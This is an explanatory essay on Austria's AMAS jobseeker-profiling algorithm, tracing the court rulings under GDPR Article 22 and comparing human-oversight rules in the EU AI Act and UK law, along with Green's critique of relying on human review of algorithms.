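*Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), gives the best account of how AMAS was meant to work. AMAS calculated the probability that a jobseeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten inputs: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and time registered with the service. The result put the person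 in one of three groups. PPC Land describes the support planned for these groups.

| Prospects | Planned support |
|---|---|
| High | Quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive support, with every kind of service available |
| Low | 90 to 95% of support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

In Sweden, a lower score led to more help. In Austria, the service planned to give the most support to jobseekers with medium prospects, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. This makes sense if programmes help that group most, but the Austrian algorithm, AMAS, forecast only jobseekers' chances of employment, not how much a programme would improve them.

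Our cook's age and back injury might both count against her. If she fell just below the cutoff for the middle group, she would lose access to an expensive course unless her advisor moved her up. Advisors were supposed to discuss the result with the jobseeker, make the final choice of group themselves, and record any disagreement in the support agreement. They also had to consider things that AMAS left out, such as motivation, debts, addiction and housing.

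### The ban and the first annulment

On 16 August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned the system with effect from January 2021, unless the employment service had a suitable legal basis by then. It objected mainly that profiling produces new information about people, so a statute must expressly allow it, but the service's statute set out only general tasks.

The authority also saw a breach of Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisors, but jobseekers couldn't hold the service to those guidelines, and nobody outside it could check whether staff followed them. An advisor might rely on the score alone in some cases.

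On 18 December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It considered the statute sufficient and read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had argued that shorter appointments could lead advisors to routinely adopt the score. The court replied that this concerned how well the service prevented misuse, which was separate from whether the processing was lawful. This let the court ignore the working conditions that largely determine whether review is more than nominal.

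By then the service had already deleted the system. VOL.AT reports that the ban also covered storing and processing the data. AMS head Johannes Kopf said in a statement that in autumn 2020 the service therefore had to delete everything it had developed for AMAS, at a loss of about €2.5 million. PPC Land reports that the voluntary pilot continued during the litigation, which is hard to reconcile with Kopf's account.

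### The Supreme Administrative Court's ruling

The data protection authority appealed. The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks after it, on 21 December 2023. The court rejected the authority's main objection, holding that the employment service's statute listed the kinds of data the service could use and described its tasks clearly enough, and did not have to mention the algorithm. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against profiling in 2018 because the Polish statute lacked such a list.

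Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof nevertheless overturned the annulment because of Article 22. After SCHUFA, giving advisors the final say was no longer enough, since the bank in that case had the final say too. The court accepted that guidelines and training might show that advisors didn't rely exclusively on AMAS. But if the score still mainly determined a person's group, calculating it would itself be an automated decision.

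The lower court hadn't established the facts needed to settle this: which other factors advisors would consider, how much weight these would carry, and exactly how advisors were supposed to use the score. The Supreme Administrative Court therefore sent the case back for a hearing.

A finding that AMAS was decisive would probably have made its use unlawful, because the employment service's statute contained no rule that authorised automated decisions with the necessary safeguards. The lower court could still look for another legal basis.

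The service could also have argued that its decisions lacked the legal or similarly significant effects that Article 22 requires. Under Austrian law, jobseekers have no enforceable right to a particular support plan, and a plan does not directly trigger a benefit sanction. But losing access to an expensive course could affect someone's life as much as a refused loan, so this defence looks weaker than the argument that advisors made the decision.

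### Why the employment service won in 2025

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again. This time it applied the SCHUFA test and concluded that advisors would have played a substantive part. PPC Land quotes the court as saying that advisors were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value in individual cases. The court relied mostly on facts about the planned procedure.

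| Fact | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Advisors could correct the AMAS result | How often they would do so, and whether rightly |
| They had to interview the jobseeker first | Whether the interview would be long enough to reveal an error |
| They received training on factors that AMAS left out | Whether they would notice these factors in a real case |
| They could read an explanation and ask a local AMAS representative to check the result | Whether a busy advisor would ask |
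| The software could not overwrite their corrections | Whether they would make any |
| The service would monitor for routine acceptance | What the monitoring would find |

Each office also had an ombudsman for complaints. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation on AI in public administration, adds that advisors were to treat AMAS as a second opinion and take jobseekers' concerns about it seriously.

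These were reasonable safeguards, and some were better than Poland's. The Polish ministry monitored the changes advisors made, whereas Austria planned to look for advisors who made too few. But Polish advisors also had the formal power to reject a result and hardly ever used it. A judge who knew only the Polish rules might have expected many more overrides.

Monitoring would have needed many cases to work. Suppose an advisor who reviews properly would correct 10% of results. The chance that she makes no corrections in 20 cases is 12% (0.9²⁰), so a short run without corrections is weak evidence that an advisor isn't reviewing properly. After 50 cases, the chance is 0.5%. But advisors who know about the monitoring could avoid attention by changing a few results at random.

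The court saw no indication that advisors would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. This is weak evidence, since a system that never ran nationally had little chance to show how advisors would use it. The pilot could have provided better evidence, such as the share of results that advisors changed and what happened when they couldn't see the score. If anyone recorded this, the records were presumably lost with everything else in autumn 2020.

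Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that its processing is lawful, which is a reason to count the lack of evidence against the service. But the authority had banned the system in advance, and it seems unfair to require a service to produce override statistics for software it may not use. The 2025 court also answered the question, raised in the 2023 judgment, of how advisors were meant to use the score. Its conclusion is therefore defensible as a ruling on a planned procedure, but it doesn't establish that advisors would have caught wrong results.

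*Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), from the EU agency Eurofound, notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Eurofound also reads the ruling as supporting continued use of AMAS, but the system was no longer available. Kopf said the service would not revive it and that today one would probably use AI instead of its regression calculations.

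A later credit-scoring case shows that individuals can find it hard to rely on the SCHUFA test. A man had asked a credit agency for information about its scoring, and a lower court found that a poor score could lead a mail-order company to refuse purchases on credit. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that judgment in June because the lower court had not identified a specific decision about him. A possible effect was not enough to entitle him to an explanation of the scoring logic.

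This could be a serious obstacle for a jobseeker. Our cook would know that she had been refused a course, but the employment service would have the evidence of whether the score or the advisor's own judgement had decided it. She might need the explanation to find out whether she was entitled to one. In its study of AMAS, the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) recommended giving jobseekers rights of access and objection, holding public consultations and training advisors in new skills.

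### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of every system classed as high-risk, whereas under the GDPR, human involvement can put a decision outside the scope of Article 22. AMAS would probably have had to meet the AI Act's requirement even though the court found that advisors made the decisions.

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. Employment services' tools could fall under several of them.

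| Tool | Relevant use in the annex | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Score that determines who can get coaching | Eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services | Whether coaching is "essential" |
| System that assigns people to vocational courses | Access or assignment to vocational training | Which course providers count as training institutions |
| Ranking of jobseekers for a vacancy | Recruitment and selection of candidates | Few, if employers or advisors choose from the ranking |
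| Ranking of vacancies for a jobseeker | Recruitment, which includes targeted job advertisements | Whether a suggestion counts as an advertisement |

A tool on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people in the GDPR's sense, so calling a jobseeker's score a second opinion wouldn't exempt the tool. The Act also covers only AI systems, which generally excludes software that only applies rules people have written. Poland's points formula would probably have fallen outside the Act, although it restricted advisors more than many machine-learning tools do.

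Article 14 mainly concerns how providers design a system, which people must be able to oversee effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate, the design must enable them to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in a particular case. The article also explicitly requires the design to enable them to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for decisions.

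Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had been warned that their AI could lead them to discriminate followed its recommendations as often as those using the fair AI. Green also cites research finding that automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. An employment service could meet the awareness requirement with a short course and still have advisors who miss most errors.

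Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article doesn't mention caseloads or minutes per case, but "support" can reasonably include time, because an advisor can't do a 15-minute check in three minutes. Organisations must also monitor the systems, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

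A service that builds its own tool, as Sweden's did, has the duties of both provider and user. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems, and describe their oversight arrangements in the assessment. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in it. The Swedish coaching letters would be a poor model for this because they list factors without giving their values.

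None of these rules sets a minimum error-detection rate or requires a service to show that review improves decisions. Regulators could partly address this by asking for the results of planted-error tests, since a service can hardly show that its oversight works if it has never checked whether advisors notice mistakes.

Employment services have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the main duties on systems in the annex. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless a significant design change made the rules apply sooner.

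The GDPR may also change. *Newsletter Nr. 3/2025* (2025), from the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde), reports that the European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, including a new definition of personal data. A narrower definition should make little difference to an employment service's dealings with jobseekers, because the service knows who they are.

### The United Kingdom's test

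The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule after leaving the EU, then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into law an idea that European regulators had added through guidance.

Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This resembles the SCHUFA approach, but the Act makes it one factor and doesn't specify how much profiling is too much. The government can also make regulations that define certain kinds of case as having, or not having, meaningful human involvement. It could use this power to require evidence of how advisors actually decide, or to declare fairly cursory review sufficient.

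Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. An organisation may generally take significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them, lets them respond, provides human intervention on request and allows them to contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data. If the employment service used the cook's back injury to refuse her a course automatically, it would normally need her explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest.

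This arrangement gives a service less reason to pretend that advisors decide. An EU service that admits its review is nominal may have to stop using the tool, while a British one can often keep using it with safeguards. But those safeguards depend heavily on people objecting after the decision. Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to request a review. Correcting a wrong decision can also be slow, Green adds, and the course may be full by the time the cook wins her case.

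### Green's objection

Green thinks better definitions of human involvement won't solve the main problem. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require meaningful human input. All three approaches assume that people can supervise algorithms reliably. Green disputes this, partly because reviewers give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasizes.

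A rule that relies on such people can make matters worse by making a poor tool look safe. Green points out that the Austrian service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere second opinion when critics attacked it. The rule can also shift responsibility to the people with the least control. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors had more control over its use than the investigators did.

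Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case. The state's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that never changes a sentence has no purpose, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

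AMAS faced a milder version of this dilemma. Kopf wanted it to speed up support and get people into work more successfully. It could do this only by changing some decisions, but to stay outside Article 22 it had to avoid decisively guiding them. It could meet both conditions, for example if a forecast prompted an advisor to ask questions she would otherwise have skipped. But the more often advisors change their decisions to fit the score, the weaker the case that AMAS falls outside Article 22, even if those changes help jobseekers.

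Green proposes two stages of institutional oversight. First, the agency has to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It also has to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If it can't, it shouldn't use the tool. Second, the agency has to publish this justification, and it may start using the tool only after democratic review and approval.

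In Austria, this would have brought the argument about advisors forward to the pilot, before the national launch. The service could have measured how often advisors caught planted errors and how their decisions differed when they couldn't see the score. The public could also have discussed whether people with poor prospects should lose access to expensive training, a political choice that advisors couldn't correct case by case.

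A requirement for prior proof needs an exception for trials. The American child-protection researchers could estimate that access to a risk score reduced injuries only because a county let some teams use it. If an agency needs evidence of benefit before anyone may use a tool, it can never collect that evidence in real conditions. A sensible version of Green's rule would first allow a limited trial with its own approval and an end date. Public approval can also fail as a check, since a popular tool may be inaccurate and people may overlook a confusing report.

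The strongest reply to Green is that reviewers often fail because of working conditions, which services can change, so these failures don't prove that people are incapable of the task. Policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all contributed to Poland's low override rate, and time pressure led people solving the alien puzzles to follow poor advice more often.

Green partly accepts this. He says that how far better design could improve oversight is an open empirical question, and suggests studying measures such as having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts that training and design can remove the problem entirely, because agencies adopt algorithms they expect to predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes.

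In employment services, this objection is strong when advisors only make their own forecast from the facts the algorithm already uses, but weaker when they have other information, such as that a jobseeker is about to start a job. An agency can also be wrong to expect its tool to outperform staff, since advisors in Fribourg made better forecasts than the algorithm.

But better working conditions for advisors don't help jobseekers until the service provides them. An agency could promise long interviews to get a tool approved and then cut them to save money. Green's procedure could guard against this if approval covered the working conditions as well as the software. If advisors caught enough planted errors in a trial with 100 clients each, the approval would apply to that caseload, and a service that wanted to give each advisor 200 clients would have to test them again.
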